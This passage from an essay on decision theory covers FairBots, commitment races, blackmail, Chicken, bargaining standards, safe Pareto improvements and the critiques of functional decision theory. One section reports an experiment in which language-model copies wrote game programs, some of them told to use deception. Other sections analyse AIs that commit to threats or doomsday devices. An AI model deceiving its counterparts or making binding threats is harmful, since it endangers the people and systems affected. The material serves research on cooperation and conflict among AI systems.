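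Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's *commitment* rather than on the resulting action. In their example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. The lawyers know each other's types, so neither has to work out the other's action before choosing their own. With the payoffs above, both spouses get $3 if both hire flexible lawyers, and a spouse who switches to a tough one gets $1. A spouse who chooses a move without hiring a lawyer also gets at most $1 against a flexible lawyer.

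Devices of this kind can reach outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can't. Suppose two people each decide whether to fight for a prize. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that person gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. If they randomise separately with the same odds, they can get at most 3.125 each on average. With these devices, each can instead submit a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and give the prize to the first player if the result is below one half and to the second otherwise. Neither player can shift the odds as long as the other's number is random, so each gets 5 on average. If one player submits a different device, the other's device fights.

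This is ordinary game theory. A spouse hires a lawyer, and the other lawyer notices and acts differently as a result. Kalai and colleagues add that there are usually many such equilibria, and that two parties are unlikely to sign the same contract without talking first. McAfee's program has this drawback too. FairBots need less agreement beforehand, but they still need access to each other's code.

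### Does one program's output influence the other's?

Critch thinks his result challenges causal decision theory (CDT). He imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, set to print their moves at the same time. The first FairBot finds its proof and decides to cooperate before the second prints anything, so the second's output has no causal effect on the first. The second would apparently do better, by causal reasoning, to print "defect" and collect $4. But no program can get $4 from a FairBot, since a FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Critch concludes that the second FairBot cannot treat its decision as independent of the first's.

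In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni replies that a follower of CDT can cooperate in this way too, by submitting a FairBot or a program like McAfee's or Oesterheld's. The other program then reads the submitted code, which causes it to cooperate.

Critch considers what a program should do while it runs, while DiGiovanni considers what a player should do when she chooses the program. Her choice has an ordinary causal effect on the other program's move, so CDT, evidential decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT) can all recommend a FairBot. Once the FairBot is running, it makes no decisions in the sense that interests decision theorists. It searches for a proof and does what its code specifies, without comparing payoffs.

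CDT and FDT recommend different moves if the program that runs is a reasoner that compares payoffs. Suppose it knows it is facing a FairBot and is simple enough for the FairBot to prove things about. If it follows CDT, it holds the FairBot's move fixed and defects. The FairBot then finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so each side gets $1. If it follows FDT, it reasons that the FairBot's move depends on its own output, so it cooperates and each side gets $3. An agent that never got to choose its code, but whose code others can read, therefore does better here by following FDT.

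DiGiovanni accepts that a follower of CDT will defect if she suddenly finds herself in a one-off prisoner's dilemma with no way to commit, but expects that advanced AI systems will often be able to commit. A commenter objected that someone who keeps making such commitments is in effect following a theory like FDT. DiGiovanni answered that making such commitments differs from following FDT when a commitment would not causally influence anyone, as when someone first hears of the counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads. More generally, DiGiovanni distinguishes being an agent whom others observe and reward from acting as such an agent would when nobody had the chance to observe it.

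The FairBot proof shows that two agents can each base a decision on a correct forecast of the other's, with neither going first and without an endless regress. This is as clear a case of logical dependence as anyone has produced. But the programs can depend on each other in this way only because each has received the other's code, and sharing one's code is about as complete a signal as anyone could send. A blackmailer who has only formed an impression of her victim has much less information.

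The proof also doesn't solve the problem of impossible suppositions. It compares different programs, all of which could exist, to show that nobody can get $4 from a FairBot. This doesn't require supposing that a particular FairBot prints "defect" with its code unchanged, which is the kind of supposition FDT requires a blackmail victim to make.

### Language models as authors and readers

Language models can write and read programs, so researchers can now run such games as experiments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They gave models the code of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

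The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when every name was a meaningless string. The accuracy of Mistral Small, a weaker model, rose from 40% to 80% on the original code when it reasoned step by step. The models made more mistakes about programs that choose partly at random. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the task was much easier than a FairBot's. These programs respond to an opponent's past moves, not its code, so a model never had to predict a program that was predicting it.

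In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing went through ten stages, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. At each stage, each copy saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one. The two new programs then played ten rounds, and each could read the other's current code while running.

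One of the two games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of his own colour. If he takes a coin of the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points.

The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. The models still adjusted to each other, but they did so between stages, when they rewrote their programs. Another model, acting as judge, classified only about 10% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat. Players in a repeated game have ordinary reasons to cooperate, so these results are evidence that models can respond sensibly to one another's strategies, but hardly any evidence that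 they use logical dependence.

One of the deceptive copies wrote a program for the Coin Game that looked ahead. For each possible move, the program predicted the opponent's response, then picked the move with the best result. But it made the prediction with a simple greedy rule of its own and didn't run the opponent's code, so by FDT's standard the prediction didn't depend on the opponent's decision procedure.

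The deceptive copies gained little from their instructions, and all three kinds did best when paired with a cooperative copy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds would spread in a large population if those with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, the copies that maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative copies was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive copies.

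## What happens when both sides reason this way?

The blackmailer in the earlier examples forecasts what her victim will do and adapts to it. In Chicken, each driver can do this to the other. With the payoffs given earlier, going straight is better than swerving when the other driver is more likely than not to swerve.

Suppose Alice reasons as the blackmail victim does. She thinks Bob will have foreseen whatever she decides and made his best reply, so she goes straight, sure that he will swerve. Bob reasons the same way about her, so he goes straight too and they crash.

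The philosopher Edward McClennen used this crash as an objection to standard game theory. Game theorists often assume that a rational player expects her opponent to have foreseen her conclusion. McClennen argued that anyone who assumes this might as well choose as if she moved first and her opponent were watching. Gibbard agreed that choosing this way is foolish but denied that the assumption leads to it. He argued that Alice can expect Bob to have foreseen what she will do without expecting that he would have foreseen any other choice she might make. He also suggested that the correct theory of rationality may permit more than one choice, in which case Bob could know the theory and know that Alice follows it without knowing what she will do.

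A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) can reply that Alice was wrong about Bob. She thought he would predict her choice and give way, but he goes straight because he expects her to give way. FDT gives good advice only to someone who knows what depends on what. This defence is fair, but it doesn't tell Alice how to find out what Bob's choice depends on, since his reasoning depends partly on how he thinks she reasons.

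Choosing a policy instead of a move doesn't help. Suppose each driver can either lock the wheel straight ahead or watch, which means predicting the other driver's move and making the best reply. If two watchers meet and both predict correctly, one goes straight and the other swerves. Each gets 2.5 on average if they are equally likely to be the one who swerves. A driver who locks against a watcher gets 4 and the watcher gets 1. If both lock, both get 0. This is Chicken again, with 2.5 in place of the 3 that each driver gets when both swerve. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) makes the same point with "HawkBot", a program that always goes straight. Either Alice would give way to a HawkBot, which gives Bob a reason to become one, or she wouldn't, which makes her more or less a HawkBot herself.

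Better forecasting has limits too. Gibbard describes ampeh, a game from Ghana in which two girls clap and then jump onto one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as her opponent, and the other tries not to. If two robots that could read each other's programs played it, at least one would have to fail to predict the other in time, because they can't both succeed. In Chicken, both forecasts can be right, as long as one driver goes straight and the other swerves. But either driver could be the one who swerves, and foresight alone doesn't determine which. The FairBots described earlier had an easier task, because both did well from the same outcome.

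### Twins and strangers

Exact twins don't have this problem. If Alice knows that Bob's choice will match hers, she expects 3 from swerving and 0 from going straight, so she swerves. Tossing separate coins wouldn't raise their payoffs. If each twin goes straight with probability q, each gets 3 − q − 2q² on average, which is highest when q is zero.

Alice needn't be sure that Bob is her twin. Let m be the chance that he is, and suppose she is certain that he will swerve if he isn't. Going straight is then worth 4(1 − m) and swerving is worth 3, so she should swerve if m is above one quarter. So a moderate chance of logical dependence can make a driver swerve even if she expects every stranger to swerve.

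Now suppose Alice and Bob are strangers who reason separately, and both are updateless. Each follows the policy that looks best by their prior, the probabilities they started with. Alice's prior gives Bob a 70% chance of swerving, so going straight is worth 2.8 to her and swerving 2.4. Bob's prior gives Alice a 60% chance of swerving, which makes going straight worth 2.4 to him and swerving 2.2, so both go straight.

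The two drivers might see each other's locked wheels in time to stop. A driver who updates on what she sees would then swerve. An updateless driver may not, because a policy of yielding to locked wheels gives the other driver a reason to lock his. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are playing ordinary Chicken, where they move simultaneously and nothing guarantees that their priors agree.

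Even if the drivers' expectations about each other agreed, they would still do worse than twins. In the equilibrium where both drivers act alike, each goes straight half the time and expects the other to do the same. They crash one time in four and get an average payoff of 2 each, compared with 3 for twins.

### Commitment races

Schelling's driver wanted the other driver to see her commitment before he made his own. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers what happens when everyone wants this. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about the expected consequences of their acts will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats. Each can therefore gain by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, which pushes all of them to commit sooner than is wise.

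"Before" refers to the order in which an agent learns things, and clock time is only a helpful metaphor for that order. Suppose Alice fixes her policy in 2030 and Bob fixes his in 2040. If Bob never considers what Alice has done, her ten-year lead doesn't help her. If Alice works out in 2030 what Bob will do and adapts to it, then Bob has in effect moved first, and she would have done better to think less about him.

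Decision theories differ on when it is too late to commit. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, a researcher obtains an artificial agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. After he has the code, but before he decides, the agent has a chance to alter itself so that it will never pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) declines, because nothing it does now can change the old code the researcher is studying. If it is sure he will predict that it pays, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the alteration, which would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) alters itself, because the researcher can predict this from the old code.

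Hasty commitments can be disastrous. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing bullies, but define bullying slightly differently. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war over this difference.

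Two respectable bargaining standards can recommend very different splits. Alice and Bob have $100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Alice can use all of it, but Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $66.67 and Bob $33.33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If Alice has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $116.67, so they get nothing.

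Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who foresee this have to balance the benefits of thinking longer against the advantage of committing early, so they may be less wise when they commit than they later become. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding. An AI system might be able to bind itself on a whim just by altering its code, which people usually can't do. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and notes that concern for reputation usually limits threats in ordinary life.

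The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each learns too late that the other has done the same, much like Schelling's bargainers who sign binding offers by post. Each could have added a clause withdrawing the demand if it conflicted with the other's. But an opponent who knew of the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

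### When working out more is a handicap

Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in which greater computing power is a disadvantage. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but she understands its decision theory and knows how powerful it is. The agent can simulate her completely, so it finds out whether she has filled box B and treats this as settled. It then takes both boxes, since that gets it another $1,000 either way. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything, so she leaves box B empty. The agent correctly works out that the box is empty and gets $1,000. A weaker agent that had to choose without knowing her forecast could have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

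Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the program is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9, confident that it will predict this and write 1. It does, so he gets $9 and the program gets $1. The human gets more because the program can predict him much better than he can predict it.

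The program might have done better with a policy of writing 5 whatever the human wrote, but only if the human would have noticed. He relied on a rumour about the program's powers and didn't work out its policy, so by FDT's standard his 9 doesn't depend on what the program does. The program's best reply to a fixed 9 is 1. Two players who both trusted such a rumour would both write 9 and get nothing.

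In Drescher's problem, the agent could decide, before running the simulation, to take one box whatever the simulation shows. This would make it updateless about its own calculations as well as its observations. But like an agent in a commitment race, it would then have to choose which results to ignore before it has them, when it may understand very little.

Yudkowsky argued that updateless agents don't have to avoid learning things, because they respond to each discovery as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but thought the agent's past self still faced the difficulty of deciding when the agent's actions should depend on what it learns. If they depend on the opponent's move, the agent can avoid a crash, but the opponent can also influence what the agent does. Agents with different priors will make this tradeoff differently, and Soto knew of no convincing argument that most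 very intelligent agents would end up with priors that let them coordinate.

A commenter proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but always use the results of their own calculations. By their own judgment, thinking clearly would then never leave them worse off, which would remove much of the pressure behind commitment races. The commenter accepted that such agents would do badly in a counterfactual mugging that depended on the result of a calculation instead of a coin toss, but saw no reason to expect many cases like that. Soto doubted that everyone would accept this rule, since an agent that broke it might benefit from others following it.

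*Open-minded updatelessness* is meant to correct for the past self's ignorance. The agent does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, while still ignoring information that would weaken its bargaining position. If Bob had committed to the Nash solution because he had never heard of any other, he could now consider the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent commitments that are merely ill-informed. But Bob might know both solutions well and still prefer the one that gives him $50, in which case being open-minded would make no difference. DiGiovanni also doubts that agents could easily show one another that they choose this way, since updating on what they learn works well in nearly every other situation.

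Soto gives a good reason not to assume that more intelligent agents will solve this problem. As a Go program improves, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't. Bargaining may resemble playing against a copy, because better reasoners can find better ways to take a larger share as well as better ways to cooperate. The comparison doesn't show which of these skills will grow faster.

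### Can the blackmailer commit first?

If a victim can resolve to refuse whatever the blackmailer does, the blackmailer can presumably resolve to make the threat whatever the victim would do. Soares and Fallenstein rule this out by stipulating that their blackmailer is very averse to risk and acts only when he is quite sure of being paid. Without that stipulation, blackmail is much like Chicken. Each side wants the other to adapt, and if neither does, both are ruined.

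Suppose some blackmailers threaten everyone, while the rest threaten only people who would pay. Suppose also that some victims always refuse and the rest pay. How common must the uncompromising people on one side be before people on the other side would do better to compromise?

| | Demand of $1,000, harm of $1,000,000 to each side | Demand of $100 million, harm of $150 million to each side |
|---|---|---|
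| Threatening everyone pays if refusers make up less than | 0.1% of victims | 40% of victims |
| Refusing pays if those who threaten everyone make up less than | 0.1% of blackmailers | 67% of blackmailers |

With the small demand, the payoffs favour neither side. Threatening everyone is a mistake if a few targets refuse, and refusing is a mistake if a few blackmailers threaten everyone. With the large demand, refusing remains worthwhile even when far more blackmailers threaten everyone, because paying is nearly as bad as the threatened harm.

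Refusers have another advantage if blackmailers study their victims one at a time. Blackmailers who foresee that a victim would refuse leave him alone, so he benefits from his own policy. A blackmailer who threatens everyone loses whenever she meets a refuser, and if her stubbornness persuades other victims to pay, most of the profit goes to other blackmailers. This favours refusal in a large population, but the advantage disappears between two agents who have studied only each other.

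DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be uncommon because they are riskier than fair ones, which a wider range of agents will accept. But an agent with unusual values or an optimistic prior might think the risk worthwhile. It also doesn't help for the victim to announce that he is already committed and that the blackmailer should therefore adapt, because she can say the same to him.

### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

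Bargainers can also disagree over a fair-sounding split, even when neither sees the other as a blackmailer. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. A follower of CDT accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who foresees this offers no more.

Someone who rejected every offer below $5 would deter unfair proposals, but he would also get nothing whenever he met a person with a slightly different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's solution is to reject unfair offers just often enough that making them doesn't profit the proposer. If a fair share is $5 and the proposer offers $4, she keeps $6 if the responder accepts. He accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so that she averages slightly less than the $5 she would have kept by making a fair offer.

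| Offer | Proposer keeps | He accepts with probability just under | He averages about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

If the proposer thinks $4 is fair, she and the responder still reach a deal about five times in six. As with blackmail, the responder's rule can influence her offer only if she foresees it, because once she has offered $4, rejecting it only costs him $4.

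DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in this way, and argues that it prevents conflict only under one of two doubtful assumptions. The first is that nearly everyone capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt it. That might happen if they all reasoned so similarly that each one's choice settled the others', but sharing a decision theory doesn't guarantee that, as DiGiovanni argued about strangers who both follow FDT. The second is that the other side will choose its best reply to the policy. But someone who adopts the Fair Policy refuses to adapt to the other side's demands for fear of exploitation, and the other side may refuse to adapt to the policy for the same reason.

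This is a strong objection to the claim that the policy solves bargaining, but a weaker objection to adopting it. Suppose a share h of proposers will offer $4 whatever happens, while the rest will offer $5 to someone who follows the policy and $4 to someone who always accepts $4. Following the policy earns an average of 5(1 − h) + 3.33h dollars, which is more than the $4 from always accepting as long as h is below 60%. Some meetings with proposers who never offer more than $4 will still end with nothing for either side.

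Another of Yudkowsky's proposals would waste less. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists alternatives that are progressively worse for both sides, with its own loss larger than the other's. Both move down their lists until they reach the same outcome. Neither side gains by starting with a greedier demand, and even a poor deal leaves both better off than a fight would.

DiGiovanni objects that one side may refuse to take part. Suppose an AI called Clippy expects its rival, Friendly, to back down without a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a ruinous conflict and may demand more than it otherwise would. Clippy therefore declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is hard to do.

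### Making the crash less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* makes the result better for both sides whatever happens, without settling who will give way. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.) Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The players agree to make conflict less harmful but keep bargaining as if it were as harmful as before.

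Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken with a worse crash, which gives each driver a payoff of −9. Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0. He would never concede without being paid, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, and the drivers can agree to pay each other.

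Before they drive, each secretly writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have already agreed what will follow from each pair of answers:

| Answers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "swerve" | 3 each | 4 each | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |
| One "straight", one "swerve" | 5 for "straight", 1 for "swerve" | 5 for "straight", 3 for "swerve" | Bob concedes and Alice pays him the share that his answer earns |
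| Both "straight" | −9 each | −2 each on average | A lottery decides: 5 chances in 12 that they crash, 7 in 12 that both swerve |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which answer is better for a driver, who should still choose "straight" only if the other has more than a 5/6 chance of choosing "swerve". The drivers therefore have no reason to play this game differently from the original. Even if Alice and Bob are each sure that the other will give way, both will still welcome the agreement.

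Agreements like this aren't always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that they are considerably more common in randomly generated games when the players can pay each other. If the players can also contract with an outsider for payments that depend on their answers, such agreements exist in almost every game except those in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

These agreements work by ordinary commitment and don't need logical dependence, but both sides must be able to bind themselves. DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé study how programs could do this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, it proposes outcomes that are better for both than the conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two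 AIs that demand 50% and 80% of the say over a successor's values. Without renegotiation, the clash would lead one of them to set off a doomsday device. With it, they would still fight for control, but without the device.

An agent can also adopt a *surrogate goal*, which means coming to care about something new so that others threaten that instead of what it originally valued. It has to give in to the new threats exactly as often as it would have to the old ones. If a threat fails, the opponent destroys something the agent didn't originally care about. A surrogate goal could backfire for the blackmail victim, because he can deter the blackmailer only because a failed threat would cost her $1,000,000. If she could carry out a substitute threat for free, she would have no reason not to threaten him.

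People who know that an arrangement will make conflict less harmful may demand more from the start, as insured drivers may take less care. An opponent who expects this won't take part in the arrangement. As a safeguard, the 2026 agenda considers requiring an agent either to make the same demands whether or not the opponent takes part, or to make the demands it would have made if it had never expected the opponent to take part. The agenda leaves open which of these an opponent would insist on. The two sides may also want different improvements, so they could end up bargaining over which to adopt. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give conditions under which both sides would choose to take part and neither would then do worse than by conceding everything. The agenda treats some of those conditions as open to question.

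The agenda's immediate concern is that someone will rule out these agreements by accident. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then left no humans to give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal even if everyone would have wanted it to. The group plans to test whether current models make or recommend commitments that close off such options, and says the models it has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about them.

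## Is it rational to keep the commitment after it has failed to deter?

Refusing to pay can't prevent a threat that a blackmailer has already sent. Suppose that refusing at that point is irrational, and that she knows her victim will do whatever is rational when the time comes. She then expects him to pay even if he resolved earlier to refuse, so she threatens him. A stubborn fool would be safe from her, and so would a man with a trustee. Functional decision theory (FDT) is supposed to protect a clear-headed man who has no trustee and cares only about money, but it can do so only if refusing is still rational after he receives the threat.

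### Ruin or a dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man who has done something that would ruin him if it came out. He can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. She is extremely good at predicting how her victims will react, but she can make mistakes. He is certain that he will never be in such a position again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay. A man who would refuse would probably never have received the threat, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone who has received it, because he can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

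By the rule given earlier, FDT recommends refusing here only if the blackmailer's error rate is below the payment divided by the harm. If the payment is $1 and ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, the blackmailer must wrongly threaten fewer than one refuser in a million. A commenter accused Schwarz of missing this. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be that accurate without being perfect, and that his objection needs only one such case.

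Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict to people who don't share it. The LessWrong user dxu argued that Schwarz was assuming too much, because the man who takes himself to be the real victim might be only the version of himself that the blackmailer considered when she made her forecast, and very likely is if he refuses. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

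The user's argument is stronger if the blackmailer ran a simulation of the man detailed enough to have experiences, since he then couldn't tell whether he was the real man or the simulation. But then even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) might refuse, because a refusal inside the simulation would cause the blackmailer to leave the real man alone. If she instead worked out her forecast on paper, he has no reason to doubt that he is the real man holding the letter.

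### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case, Bomb, in which the agent faces death rather than ruin. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her, and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The predictor also left a note explaining that the bomb is there because the woman was expected to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

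FDT recommends taking the left box, even with the bomb in it. A policy of taking the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box almost always costs $100. If the woman would pay $10 million to avoid that death, the risk costs her, on average, far less than a trillionth of a cent.

MacAskill thinks any decent theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When someone is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. The woman can see the bomb, so by this principle she should pay the $100.

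The wording is unclear about what the simulation was shown. If it was shown an empty left box, the woman could have a policy of taking that box when it is empty and avoiding it otherwise. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the chooser would do on seeing a bomb.

Few people would believe in such a predictor, and FDT's advice changes if they don't. Suppose the woman had thought beforehand that the predictor might be a fraud who plants bombs at random half the time. If we value her death at $10 million, taking the right-hand box is the better policy when the chance of fraud is above one in 50,000, because the risk of burning then costs her more than $100 on average. MacAskill's stipulations exclude this doubt, so Bomb is still a legitimate test of the theory. But FDT would hardly ever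 advise a real person to take a box with a bomb in it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, denies that rarity makes the advice better, and adds a case in which the predictor doesn't need to err. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. The predictor wakes a man only if she expects him to cut off his leg thirty years later, for no benefit, and she is right 99.9% of the time. FDT recommends that he cut off his leg, even though he has already been awake for thirty years.

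The man with the saw is keeping a commitment that worked, like the hitchhiker who pays the driver in the city. He is better off awake with one leg than he would have been asleep for ever, so even Gauthier's later test would favour cutting. The woman in front of the bomb has gained nothing from being willing to take it. Nor has a blackmail victim gained from being willing to refuse, if that failed to deter the blackmailer. Someone could therefore accept FDT's advice about the leg and still reject it about the bomb and the blackmail.

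### Judging a choice by the odds beforehand

Demski replies to MacAskill that a policy should do well according to the probabilities that applied before the agent learned which situation she was in. He thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should also have in mind how agents get into it. In Bomb, the predictor puts nearly everyone who would take the right box in front of a bomb, but only one in a trillion trillion of those who would take the left. Demski judges each policy by how all the people who follow it fare, whether or not they face a bomb.

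MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities are often a bad guide. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and found she prefers hummus. Her earlier beliefs favor avocado, but she should obviously have hummus.

Demski answers that she should compare policies for choosing a sandwich rather than individual sandwiches. Even by her earlier beliefs, choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like is a better policy than always choosing avocado. So she has hummus, as she would if she updated on what she had learned. Comparing policies and updating can lead to different choices when what she observes depends on a forecast of how she would respond to observing it, but the selection of sandwiches didn't depend on such a forecast.

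The answer resolves the sandwich example, but a critic can still ask why the woman with the bomb should rank her options by odds she knows no longer apply. Demski says the problem is defined using those odds. MacAskill would say they describe how she came to face the problem and are irrelevant to what she should do now.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their agent refuses the blackmailer "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly", since it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who does so. Schwarz and MacAskill can agree about the advantage, but they deny that it makes the refusal rational.

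### Do followers of FDT do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on the claim that followers of FDT get more of what they want. Schwarz's blackmailer illustrates what this could mean. Suppose she wrongly threatens one refuser in ten million, and that ruin costs $1,000,000. Ten million people who would pay her lose $10 million in total, while ten million who would refuse lose only $1 million, all of it lost by one man.

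Averaged over everyone, refusers do ten times better than payers. Among the people who have received a threat, payers lose $1 and the refuser loses $1,000,000. Both comparisons are correct. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better by the first comparison, but he thinks a theory of choice should do well in the decision problems people face, however those problems came about.

MacAskill finds that the FDT paper mixes several measures of success, including the average result of facing a dilemma repeatedly and the results in possible worlds that the agent isn't in. He thinks the most common measure is how much a person would get over a lifetime by following the theory. That is a way to assess a procedure for making decisions, which he distinguishes from a standard for judging them. A chess player wins by checkmating the other king, but plays better by following rules of thumb,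 such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, he says, the best procedure for a human being would be a collection of rough habits, because nobody can do FDT or CDT calculations at every moment.

The best procedure also depends on the environment. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope her child followed another theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere, so they limit their claim to what they call fair problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. A predictor who punishes people for taking two boxes is fair because she doesn't care how they reached their decision, but one who scans people's brains and punishes those who follow CDT is unfair.

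Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a problem can seem unfair to a follower of FDT even when the outcome depends only on how people act. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona can never escape the punishment, while followers of other theories might. A proper comparison would put each theory in the equivalent position, with a follower of CDT facing a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing such equivalents. They also have no formal definition of a fair problem, though they know of no intuitively fair one in which FDT loses.

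Schwarz objects that the word "depends" is ambiguous in the definition of a fair problem. If it means evidential dependence, followers of evidential decision theory will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box. The only reading he can find on which followers of FDT do best in many fair problems is one made to suit FDT. This is a serious weakness in an argument meant to persuade followers of the other theories, because the theories disagree about which things depend on a choice, and that has to be settled before anyone can say which problems are fair.

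Schwarz's Procreation case raises the same problem. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. If his father reasoned as he does, FDT recommends having them, because otherwise he would probably not exist. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 20, and never existing 0. A family of FDT followers continues for generations, and each member gets 20. In a family of CDT followers, the first member to face the choice stays childless and gets 100, and the line ends. The CDT followers who exist are better off. FDT does better only if the comparison includes the descendants the childless man never had and counts each of them as 0.

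A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the comparison is unfair because a follower of CDT can stay childless without putting his own existence in doubt, and so faces an easier problem. This objection is awkward for a defender of FDT, because payers and refusers also tend to face different problems in the blackmail game. Most refusers never receive a threat, and the argument that FDT does better counts that difference in FDT's favor.

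### An evolutionary simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper simulated a population in which followers of the two theories competed, hoping to settle some of these questions by results instead of intuition. The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT followers, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors represented followers of CDT.

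Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time. Topper paired the agents at random 100 times in each generation. He then copied 1% of them, with high scorers more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with low scorers more likely to be removed. He also gave 0.1% a new type at random.

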